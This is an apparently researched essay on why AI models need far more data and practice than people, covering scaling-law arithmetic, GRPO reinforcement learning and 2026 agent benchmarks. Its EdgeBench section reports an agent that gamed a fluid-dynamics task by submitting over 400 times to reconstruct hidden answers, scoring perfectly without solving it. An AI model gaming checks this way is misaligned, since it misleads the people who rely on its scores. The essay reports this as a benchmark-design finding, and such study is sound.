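| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 minutes | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangerous things | 6.1 minutes | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes | 20.2 |
| Textured background, and every ladder and platform looks different | 7.6 minutes | 14.8 |
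| All these kinds of object cue masked | 20 minutes | 40 |

General expectations helped players even more than specific ones. Knowing that keys open doors was useful, but players lost more time when they could no longer tell which things on the screen were objects. In the last version they moved almost at random, and many reported that they could finish only by memorising the game.

These results show that much of people's speed comes from prior knowledge, but the rest of the gap may still be large. In a simpler game, people needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 after Dubey and colleagues replaced them with uninformative textures. A reinforcement learning agent needed about 4 million in both versions, or about 1,300 times as many as people with normal graphics and 600 times as many with the textures. The larger game was too hard for such agents, so there is no comparable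 figure for the version that took people 20 minutes. Even in that version, players knew that things fall and that the left arrow key moves the figure left. The agent was a 2018 design, and later ones learn from much less play.

### Comparing a trained model with a trained person

If a person's first 18 years count as pretraining, the fair comparison is between how fast an adult and a trained model learn something new. The LessWrong essay argues that a leading model will often pick up a new notation from one example, or use an unfamiliar programming interface correctly after reading its documentation once. By this standard, it learns about as fast as a person.

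But models need a lot of training data to acquire this ability, since the BabyLM models didn't acquire it from about as many words as a person encounters. It also leaves the weights unchanged, and Patel describes training a skill into them as extremely wasteful. For each skill, developers pay at least hundreds of experts to produce sample work and grading criteria. The model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. These figures are Patel's description of the industry rather than measurements. Evolution and childhood can't explain this difference, because the model has also had its general training by this point. The difference matters more for professional work than the 50,000-fold ratio, which mostly concerns training that developers have already paid for.

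### Would a brain-sized model need less data?

Larger models need less data to reach a given level of performance, and the brain is very large. The LessWrong essay estimates that it has about 150 trillion synapses, compared with a rumoured 10 trillion parameters for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. If one synapse corresponds to one parameter, which is a guess, the brain is 15 times as big. The essay gives this as part of the reason people learn from less data. Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold.

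His argument rests on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 in their paper on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is therefore the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little data. The researchers estimated A, B, a and b from many training runs.

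Training takes computation in proportion to N times D. At the best split of a fixed budget, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller neither helps nor hurts. The first change lowers the size term by a percent of itself, and the second raises the data term by b percent of itself. Since the two must cancel,

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and together they come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. An unlimited N removes the size term completely. The data term can then grow by a factor of (1 + b/a) before the loss returns to its old level. Because the data term is proportional to 1/D^b, the amount of data can shrink by a factor of

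(1 + b/a)^(1/b)

With the Chinchilla constants, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, this comes to about 8.5. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and their constants (about 0.35 and 0.37) give about 7. An 8.5-fold saving would reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 6,000-fold.

The derivation applies only to a model at the best split, which for Chinchilla meant about 20 tokens per parameter. Patel's figures of 5 trillion parameters and up to 100 trillion tokens fit this. But developers train many smaller models on far more data, up to 2,000 tokens per parameter according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). Such a model loses much more from being small, and the same formula then gives a possible data saving of about 200-fold. This may help explain why self-driving cars need so much data. Tesla's in-car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at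 most 32 billion parameters according to the LessWrong essay, which is several thousand times fewer than the brain's synapses. Even a 200-fold saving, however, is far smaller than the factor of 50,000.

Extrapolating to unlimited N also takes the formula well outside the conditions it describes. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) explains that scaling laws of this kind assume the model sees each piece of text only once. When text is scarce and the model goes through it repeatedly, a big model starts to memorise it instead of learning general patterns. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, which happens to be the amount Patel assigns to an adult. With standard methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, although the formula implies that larger is always better.

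After they strengthened weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, larger models improved again. The exponent for size was 1.02, compared with Chinchilla's 0.34, so the constants depend on how developers train the model. Patel's calculation is good evidence that adding parameters under the usual training method won't make models as data-efficient as people. But we can't infer much from it about what a brain-sized network could learn from 200 million words with a method nobody has found yet.

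### Buying data efficiency with computation

Until recently, developers had little reason to economise on data, because new text was cheaper than the extra computation needed to learn more from old text. This is changing. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by 3% while the computation developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

The simplest way to need less new text is to repeat the text already available. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which up to four passes over the data were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but the gains from further passes faded quickly. Kim and colleagues got more out of limited data by combining stronger weight decay with an ensemble, a set of separately trained models whose predictions they average. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much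 data to match the best result this approach could reach with unlimited computation. Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but they trained one small model to imitate an ensemble of eight and kept 83% of the benefit. When they trained a pretrained model further on mathematical text, an ensemble with 4 billion tokens beat the usual method with 73 billion.

Developers can also generate new text from the old. The LessWrong essay describes synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, in which a model learns from pairs of related documents to write one given the other, then writes additional documents for the main training run. This recovered up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have brought. In another method, a network first trains on 160 million tokens of computer-generated grid patterns, then learns from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6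 times as fast.

The largest reductions in data come from agents that learn to predict their surroundings and then practise inside their own predictions. The essay reports that EfficientZero V2 learned Atari games from about two hours of play each and scored above the human benchmark on 15 of 26. It starts with no knowledge of the world, so its results are strong evidence against the idea that neural networks always need thousands of times more experience than people. But it failed badly on some games. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and the player has to explore, it scored 100 against about 70,000 for people. Dreamer 4 learned to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training, and did much better than earlier agents that used 100 times as much data.

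Byrnes objects to using these results in a comparison with people, because an agent that practises millions of times inside its own predictions has still practised millions of times. A person who goes over a chess game in their head is mostly not taking in anything new meanwhile, so mental practice uses up part of their limited waking time. His point is fair if the question is how brains learn so quickly. But a firm that has only a few hundred examples of its own work would gain from any method that replaces examples with computation. So far, the largest savings in examples come from games, where a program can predict what happens next far more easily than in an office.

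### Three readings of the gap

Patel concludes that people are on "a different scaling curve altogether" and that scaling up today's methods won't put models on it. Byrnes agrees that the brain learns much more efficiently and expects someone to discover an algorithm that does the same. He has guessed that human-level AI could then run on a single consumer graphics card, and even be trained from scratch on one, although he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computation the brain does.

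The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap disappears when the comparison is fair, and that known techniques could close most of the rest by using more computation. On this view, no major ingredient is missing, and there is no reason to expect a breakthrough that needs little computation.

The disagreement is clearest over driving. Byrnes accepts that a teenager's 30 hours of lessons come on top of a lifetime of experience. But he asks why nobody has given a general learning algorithm 18 years of videos, games and books, followed by 30 hours on the road. He answers that no existing algorithm, whatever its size, could learn to drive that way. The essay's author concedes that a few ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving. Two years is far more than 30 hours, so even this forecast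 leaves much of the gap. Small language models trained on a child's share of words still can't do what a child does with them, which also favours Byrnes and Patel. The objections do succeed against the largest ratios, which compare a person who already knows a great deal with an untrained network.

Patel and the essay's author agree that models can take over a lot of work even if they learn inefficiently. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so it can pay for far more training than would make sense for one person. This works for tasks that many clients share, such as reconciling an account. But no developer will hire hundreds of experts to write examples about a single firm, so the approach works badly for details like one partner's habit of sending in his bills late.

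## Why does training by trial and error take so many attempts?

Developers do much of their reinforcement learning with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In GRPO, the model learns from comparisons between its attempts at the same task. Each comparison usually provides very little information, so the model needs many attempts.

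### One update, step by step

Suppose developers want an agent to get better at the law firm's reconciliation, in which it has to notice that $23,500 of lawyers' fees belongs with the client advances. One round of GRPO has four steps:

1. The model attempts the task several times, say 16. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each result and scores it 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail.
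3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
4. Training adjusts the weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

The size of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail scores:

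A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's score, m is the group's mean score and s is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass has an advantage of 1.73 and each fail has an advantage of −0.58. If only one attempt passes, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

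Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how well the model would do, and compared each attempt with that prediction. GRPO leaves out this network to save memory, so each attempt can be compared only with the others in its group. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says this is why developers often run GRPO with far more attempts per task. DeepSeek used 64 attempts per question.

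Every token in an attempt also gets the same advantage. Suppose the agent opens the right addendum, finds the misplaced fees and passes, but also wastes ten tool calls on irrelevant folders. Training makes the wasted calls more likely too. This error cancels out only over many attempts, because wasted calls are about as common in failures as in successes, while opening the addendum happens mainly in successes.

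### How little a pass or a fail tells the model

The result of a fair coin toss carries one bit of information. A result that was nearly certain in advance carries much less. If the model passes with probability p, the average information in one result, in bits, is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The table shows what this means for attempts that are independent of one another.

| Chance that one attempt passes | Most information per attempt, on average | Chance that 16 attempts all get the same score |
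|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.003% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 85% |

The last row matters for professional work because a client may want an agent that almost never fails. But an agent that already succeeds 99% of the time learns as little from each attempt as one that succeeds 1% of the time.

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares the signal from reinforcement learning with that from pretraining, where every token shows the model the right answer. He estimates that a pretraining token carries at most 16 bits for an untrained model and about 3 bits for a well-trained one. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers gets at most 0.0001 bits per token from the result. For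 agent tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which lowers the maximum to a millionth of a bit per token. He concludes that reinforcement learning offers 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes experiments consistent with this. Researchers froze a model with 8 billion parameters and trained only a small add-on with 3 million. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole model. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, so the results could hold at most 320,000 bits, well within the add-on's capacity. When the researchers trained models to imitate example text instead, small add-ons did run out of capacity.

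DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which supply at most one bit each, or 5.3 million bits in total. At Ord's 3 bits per token, a model would get that much from about 1.8 million tokens of text, which is less than 1% of what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

These limits concern the amount of information, but some information is more useful than other information. Ord grants that knowing whether you succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), which its author labels speculative, develops this into an objection. Most of the signal in pretraining concerns tokens unrelated to the task, while in reinforcement learning all of it concerns the task. The author thinks this is why a model can make strong gains in as few as ten updates. *DeepSeekMath*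 offers some support, since GRPO beat training the model to imitate its own correct answers, even though imitation provides a signal at every token.

But the essay's author accepts that so few bits can change a model only slightly. They can make it reliable at something it already does occasionally, but can't teach it a language from scratch.

Developers can get more out of each attempt by scoring its steps as well as its result. DeepSeek found that this worked better than scoring the final answer alone. But it is hard to find a scorer that can recognise a good step. DeepSeek notes that even in a well-known set of step-by-step scores, carefully prepared by trained annotators, about 20% of the labels are wrong.

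### Training on a single problem

One experiment seems to contradict this. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. Its score on 500 other mathematics problems rose from 36.0% to 74.0%. Training on 1,209 problems raised the score only slightly more, to 75.2%.

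But the model attempted that one problem more than a million times, with 1,024 attempts in each training step. It could also nearly solve the problem before training. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, and the model already gave that answer in 58% of samples. In another 6%, it gave 12.8, the slightly inaccurate figure in the answer key. When Wang and colleagues used a problem that the model almost never got right, the score on the other problems rose by only 9 points.

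Much of the improvement did not depend on rewarding correct answers. In one run, Wang and colleagues replaced the correct answer with an arbitrary number that the model could not guess. The model received almost no rewards, but its score still rose to 64.4%. A separate term in the training method, which encourages varied output, had a similar effect on its own. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gains, whether from training on one problem or many, to the model learning to put its answers in the expected format.

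The effect was also much smaller on the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, which went from 40.8% to 45.8% after training on the sail problem. Thinking Machines Lab avoided Qwen models in its main mathematics experiments because their pretraining data had already improved their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability was already present in the base model. *DeepSeekMath* contains similar evidence. After reinforcement learning, the model's most common answer to a question was right more often, but the chance that at least one of its answers was right did not rise. DeepSeek suggests this may be because the reinforcement learning used only questions from an earlier stage of training.

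Training on few different tasks does not therefore mean training with few attempts. A few tasks, or even one, can be enough to bring out a skill that a model already has, but the model may still need a million attempts. The junior accountant, by contrast, learns something new from a single explanation by her manager.

### Paying for the first successes

If reinforcement learning mainly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, developers first have to get the model to succeed occasionally. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% increases the information in each attempt about fortyfold. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* explains that developers raise it with "mid-training", in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the behaviour they want. Mid-training is needed because ordinary web text contains too few examples of anyone working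 through a task with tools.

Experts produce many of those examples. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings at Mercor and its competitor Surge for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files, and for lawyers who can write realistic reviews of company mergers. He puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) cites reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Companies already have plenty of finished spreadsheets, but those don't show the steps a banker took to build them.

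### Why a check is not enough

Besides a program that checks the result, trial-and-error training needs tasks that are cheap to attempt and that developers can reset and run again. Patel calls such tasks "grindable" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Programming is the best case because developers can make a thousand identical sealed copies of a piece of software with a missing feature, let a thousand agents work on them at once, and then delete the copies.

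Buying something on a website is just as easy to check, since the order either went through or didn't. But a thousand agents can't practise on Amazon's checkout page, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers have to build imitations of such sites for the agents to practise on, and Patel says this still takes a lot of labour.

*OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, gives an idea of the work involved. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of 1.6 hours. The developers built 31 websites, including ones for email, banking and team chat, because real sites change their layout, block bots and keep histories that nobody can reproduce. In one task, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email changes the situation partway through.

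The checks also took effort, because each task has 27 on average and the developers searched for ways an agent could pass them without completing the task. For example, if a user asks for the shortest walking route, a program that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. It cost about $72 per task. At that price, one GRPO group of 16 attempts would cost about $1,160, although a developer presumably pays less to run its own model.

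*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) later tested an agent on the same tasks, but gave it a direct way to run shell commands alongside the mouse and keyboard. It also used a different model to judge open-ended work and to play the user who answers the agent's questions. Its scores therefore can't be compared directly with the June ones, and a partial-credit score isn't comparable to the 20.6% at all.

Patel argues that agents have improved more slowly at computer use than at programming mainly because they lack repeatable practice. He adds that models see less high-quality visual data in pretraining and that video fills up their input quickly. The evidence for his main explanation is mixed. Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on the earlier OSWorld-Verified, where tasks take a person about two minutes, so agents now handle basic screen work well. On longer tasks, *OSWorld 2.0* found that agents lost track of constraints,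 guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped checks. These failures could come from too little practice on long tasks, which are the hardest to copy and repeat, or from a general difficulty with long tasks, and the test doesn't separate the two. Patel expects fast progress once agents can build accurate copies of websites themselves.

Some professional work can't be repeated. A law firm can duplicate its ledgers, reset them after every attempt and compare the results with last year's audited accounts, but it can't file 16 versions of a brief in the same lawsuit. It learns the outcome months or years later, and it can't rerun the case to find out which argument won. Patel also gives the examples of running a business and winning an election. Developers hope that skills from repeatable tasks will carry over to work like this. A lawyer who loses a case can still learn from the judge's questions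 and the other side's replies, but a pass-or-fail score doesn't include that information.

### Does the waste matter?

The number of attempts may not matter much for tasks that many clients share, because the clients also share the cost of training. If it costs $10 million to train a model to reconcile accounts reliably, and a million firms use it, the training costs $10 per firm.

Some costs recur each time a model is used. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord analyses benchmark data from OpenAI's reasoning models and finds that a gain which takes 100 times more computation during use would take 10,000 times more computation in reinforcement learning. He expects most further gains from this kind of training to depend on models producing longer reasoning, which costs money in every session. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the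 cost of reaching any particular level of capability falls fast, and that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects developers to make up for inefficient learning with tricks such as building many more practice environments, using extra computation where feedback is scarce, and training on far more experience than any person could have. He thinks AI systems will probably automate AI research before they learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. In his view, people also learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, and models differ only in degree, because they learn less from each adjustment and are worse at judging their own work. He expects models to improve at both, but concedes there is little public evidence of recent gains in the learning algorithms themselves.

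Forethought, a research organisation, thinks automated AI research could solve this problem by finding an algorithm that learns from as few examples as a person does. AlphaZero, a single learning algorithm, mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. Forethought therefore expects that an algorithm developed on computer tasks would also work on other jobs. A thousand people in each occupation could then record their work for four months, producing about 300 years of experience for each. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of such a breakthrough.

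AlphaZero is weak evidence for this, because chess and Go can be replayed perfectly and without limit, while a lawsuit can't. People are a better example, since the human brain evolved long before there were courts or accounting. They show that an efficient learning algorithm is possible, but not how long it would take to find one. Forethought also concedes that a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, and the rest of its argument depends on that automation. And firms may refuse to share their records if they fear that competitors will benefit.

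Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that much of what employees need to know is specific to their organisation, such as how its parts fit together and which mistakes people there tend to make. No shared training run can cover this for every customer. Forethought agrees that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the person who does the job.

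The law firm closes its books once a year, so it has only a few past closes for an agent to practise on. The sail problem experiment suggests a handful of tasks might be enough if the agent already gets them right some of the time. But that experiment drew on mathematics the model had already learned in pretraining, and the pretraining data is unlikely to include anything about how this firm's partners bill their clients.

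## Can an agent learn an unfamiliar job while doing it?

The law firm has too few past closes to train an agent on, so an agent would have to learn the firm's habits on the job. An agent with fixed weights can keep what it learns only as text, in its current input or in saved files. Three benchmarks from 2026 measure how well this works, using games with secret rules, technical and professional tasks that take at least half a day, and a simulated office.

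### Learning the rules of a new game

An agent that improves at a familiar task may only be recalling something from pretraining. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 20 text games written with new rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion but hard work doesn't. In another, the player chooses dishes for a king and must work out his tastes from what he accepts and refuses. The game lists the possible actions, the player picks one, and the game describes what happens. Each round, or episode, ends with a score, and then the player starts again. Agents played ten episodes of the five hardest games and five episodes of the others. They did this three times for each game, with no memory of the earlier runs.

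Li and colleagues convert every score to a percentage of a reference score, which is the best possible score where they know it and an estimate where they don't. They give the five hardest games three times the weight of the others and report three main measures:

- The *peak* is the highest score in a run, averaged over the runs. Runs with peaks of 40, 60 and 80 give a peak of 60.
- The *mean* is the average score over all episodes.
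- The *learning slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores, in points per episode.

An agent that learns faster can have a shallower slope. An agent that scores 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 over five episodes has a slope of 20. An agent that works out the game after one episode and scores 20, 100, 100, 100 and 100 has a slope of 16, even though its mean score is 84 and the first agent's is 60.

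| Player (October 2026 paper) | Peak | Mean | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 4.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 6.30 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |
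| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | 1.83 |

Claude Opus 5 had a slope of 5.13 when run in OpenCode, an open-source harness that lets the model write files and run programs. When Li and colleagues ran the same model in a simpler setup that erased its memory after each episode, the slope was −1.08. The improvement therefore comes from experience and not just from repeated tries.

### How agents compare with people

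Li and colleagues' comparison is weak evidence for their conclusion that the best people outperform the best agents. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and the human peak of 84.3 counts only the student with the highest peak in each. It may therefore combine up to 20 different people, each in a game that suited them. Luck also raises the highest of more than 20 results, whereas an agent's peak is an average over all its runs. Even so, the students lead Opus 5 in Claude Code by only 2.5 points, and with three runs per game, the standard error of that agent's peak is about as large as the lead.

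The average student reached a peak of 43.6, lower than ten of the eleven models that Li and colleagues tested in OpenCode. That figure is hard to interpret too, because the students received money for taking part and a bonus only for the highest scores, so some may not have tried very hard. They also couldn't write code, which the agents in OpenCode could. The results suggest that leading agents learn these games better than a typical paid volunteer, but they are weak evidence of how an agent would compare with a trainee accountant whose job depends on learning the work.

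The agents' higher means suggest that they stick with a good strategy once they have one, while people keep trying new things. Li and colleagues looked for this difference in the ten games where nothing changes between episodes. The similarity between a player's actions in consecutive episodes, where 1 means identical, was 0.54 for the three best students and 0.66 for agents. When their score had just dropped, the students went on to beat their own record in the following episode in 33% of cases, while the agents did so in 22%.

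These figures are only weak evidence that people explore more. The 33% comes from 13 cases out of 39, which is too few to rule out chance. Choosing students by their peaks also favours those who set new records. The agents in this comparison, including the one that remembered nothing, all used Opus 5 in simpler setups than OpenCode.

In individual games, the best students did better than Opus 5.5 at combining ingredients into valuable gems, where the player has to discover new recipes. Opus 5.5 did better in a game that requires completing the steps of a long rescue in the right order, and in one where the player tests a machine and then predicts its output. In the machine game, an agent using Opus 5 wrote a program to find the hidden rule and then checked mathematically whether any other rule would fit. One of the two best students ran 40 tests in the first episode and none in the last,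 perhaps because people, unlike agents, get tired of testing.

### When the details change but the rules don't

In the other ten games, the menus, characters or layouts change with every episode while the underlying rules stay the same. This is closer to the accountant's situation, because next year's close will involve different cases and amounts. To handle them, an agent needs to have learned why this firm treats contract lawyers' fees as an advance, because memorising where the $23,500 belongs will not help.

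Li and colleagues also ran these games with the same details in every episode to measure the effect of the changes. The table gives the learning slope over ten episodes.

| Agent | Same details | Changing details |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 |
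| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

Claude Sonnet 5 lost more than half of its slope and Opus 5 lost about a seventh. In one episode of the promotion game, for example, Opus 5 had learned from earlier bosses that the things on a boss's desk indicate which actions the boss likes. It applied this to new bosses straight away and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch, used up its limited actions, and scored 67.

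Weaker models sometimes learned nothing they could reuse. In one run of the king's banquet, GPT-5 Mini repeatedly served whichever dish was listed first, although the menu kept changing and the king had refused some of those dishes.

GPT-5.6 Sol lost half of its slope in OpenCode but none in Codex, so the harness affects how well learning carries over. This difference may partly be an artifact of the measure, though. An agent that quickly masters the control game, where details are fixed, has little left to gain, so its slope flattens. That would lower the control slope and hide a loss.

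### Keeping the full record or a summary

An agent can keep its experience in full or reduce it to lessons. The full record takes up space in the model's input, and the model has to find the useful part. Lessons are short, but they may be wrong, and the agent can't check them once the record is gone. Li and colleagues compared several methods using the same three models. One adds the complete record of earlier episodes to the input. Another, Reflexion, writes brief lessons after each episode. A third, EvoTest, rewrites the agent's instructions between episodes. The table gives the peak results.

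| What the agent keeps | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.7 | 53.4 | 48.7 |
| Full record | 63.3 | 60.9 | 48.7 |
| Lessons (Reflexion) | 61.6 | 64.8 | 53.5 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | 62.4 | 66.1 | 47.5 |
| OpenCode, for comparison | 68.5 | 74.5 | 34.0 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that full records can beat summaries, but they clearly do so only for Kimi K3. Averaged over the three models, the full record gives the best mean and slope, while Reflexion gives the best peak. Most of these differences are only a few points, which is about as much as scores vary from run to run. With Opus 5, the full record also cost more, at about $3.09 per episode compared with $0.79 for Reflexion.

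One run shows how a summary can do harm. An agent using EvoTest tried to combine jade with opal in the gem game and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then banned combining any gems of that level or the next, which ruled out many recipes it had never tried. Its score stayed the same for the last three episodes. A full record would have shown that the ban rested on a single failure.

In OpenCode, the model decides when to reread earlier results, run a calculation or check a plan. This worked better than any other method for Kimi K3 and Opus 5. For GPT-5 Mini it was the worst method, much worse than keeping nothing at all, so this freedom seems to help only models strong enough to use it.

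An agent's performance on unfamiliar tasks can depend heavily on what its harness preserves. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar visual games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it carried forward only its own notes and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its reasoning, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Twelve hours on one task

Learning a job can take much longer than a game episode. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The tasks cover science, software, optimisation, mathematical proof, games and professional work in fields like finance and law. Experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task.

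Agents can get feedback by running their own tests as often as they like or by submitting work to a judge that scores it against hidden criteria. On many of the professional tasks, the judge returns comments over several rounds, much as a client would. The harness also scores the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result, so researchers can track progress between submissions.

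In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score, with 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. GPT-5.5 scored 36.8 after two hours and 48.4 after twelve. Both models reached about three quarters of their final score in the first two hours. On the professional tasks alone, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 47.0 and GPT-5.5 reached 45.7.

When Zhu and colleagues averaged the best score so far over all the tasks, the results closely followed this curve:

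S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^b)

S(t) is the average score after t hours, and Smax is the ceiling the curve approaches. The curve reaches half of this ceiling at time tmid, and b determines how steeply it rises. Suppose b is 1 and tmid is one hour. After four hours, tmid/t is 1/4, so the score is 1/(1 + 1/4) = 80% of the ceiling. Reaching 90% takes nine hours. If b is 0.5, reaching 80% takes 16 hours instead of four.

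To explain the curve, Zhu and colleagues treat a task as a network of small parts, each worth some points, where finishing one part makes related parts easier. Let x be the share of the attainable points that the agent already has. Progress is slow at first because there is little to build on, and slow at the end because there is little left to gain. The simplest rule with both properties is

dx / d(log t) = b × x × (1 − x)

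Solving this equation gives the curve above, with x equal to S/Smax. Time appears as a logarithm because the researchers assume that each step up in difficulty multiplies how much an agent has to search. They note that the rule can fail when a task has bottlenecks or long chains of dependent steps. A year-end close has such chains, so there is no strong reason to expect an agent's progress on it to follow this curve.

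The curve explains 99.8% of the variation in the averages, and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicts the rest to within about one point. But three other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data don't single out this explanation. The averages are smooth because ByteDance Seed (2026) combined 402 curves for each model. Progress on a single task may stall for hours and then jump, so a firm that gives an agent one job can't use the average curve to predict when it will finish.

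The ceiling is the least reliable part of the fit. Opus 4.8 has a fitted ceiling of 55 points. GLM-5.1, a weaker model from the Chinese company Z.ai, has a fitted ceiling of 63, although it had reached only 37.4 after 12 hours. On these curves, GLM-5.1 would overtake Opus 4.8 after roughly two weeks of continuous work, but the longest runs lasted only three days.

### Does the agent learn or just keep trying?

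An agent's best score so far tends to rise with more attempts even if the agent learns nothing, because some attempts are lucky. During development, one agent played the dungeon game NetHack 311 times, with a best score of 1,501 and an average of 484.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour attempts, each started from scratch. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1, so luck alone can't explain the progress during the longer run.

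But in the continuous run, the agent kept its half-finished work as well as its knowledge. An accountant who had to throw away her workbook every two hours would also do worse, even if she remembered everything. An experiment that deleted the agent's files but kept its notes would separate the two effects, but Zhu and colleagues don't report one.

Another of their experiments gives better evidence that access to past experience matters. They ran Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens. Both versions could save notes to disk, but this did not fully make up for having less of the record in context. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve.

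A rising score can also mean that the agent is learning about the test instead of the job. On a fluid dynamics task, an agent submitted work more than 400 times and used the reported errors to reconstruct the hidden answers. It scored a perfect 1.000 without solving the problem, while the best genuine attempt the researchers saw scored 0.165. They found this exploit during development and revised or removed the affected tasks.

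### Does learning speed double every three months?

Zhu and colleagues also claim that agents' learning speed doubles roughly every three months. They chose 18 tasks on which models released since September 2025 had similar first-attempt scores, averaging about 7 points, and measured how many points each model gained in two hours. GPT-5.5 gained about eight times as many points as GPT-5-Codex, which was released 221 days earlier. Those two models alone imply a doubling every 74 days. The slower estimate of about three months comes from a line through the two leading models at each release date.

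The period is short and covers few generations of models, so the exact rate is very uncertain. The trend also can't continue for long on this measure, because an agent that starts at 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93.

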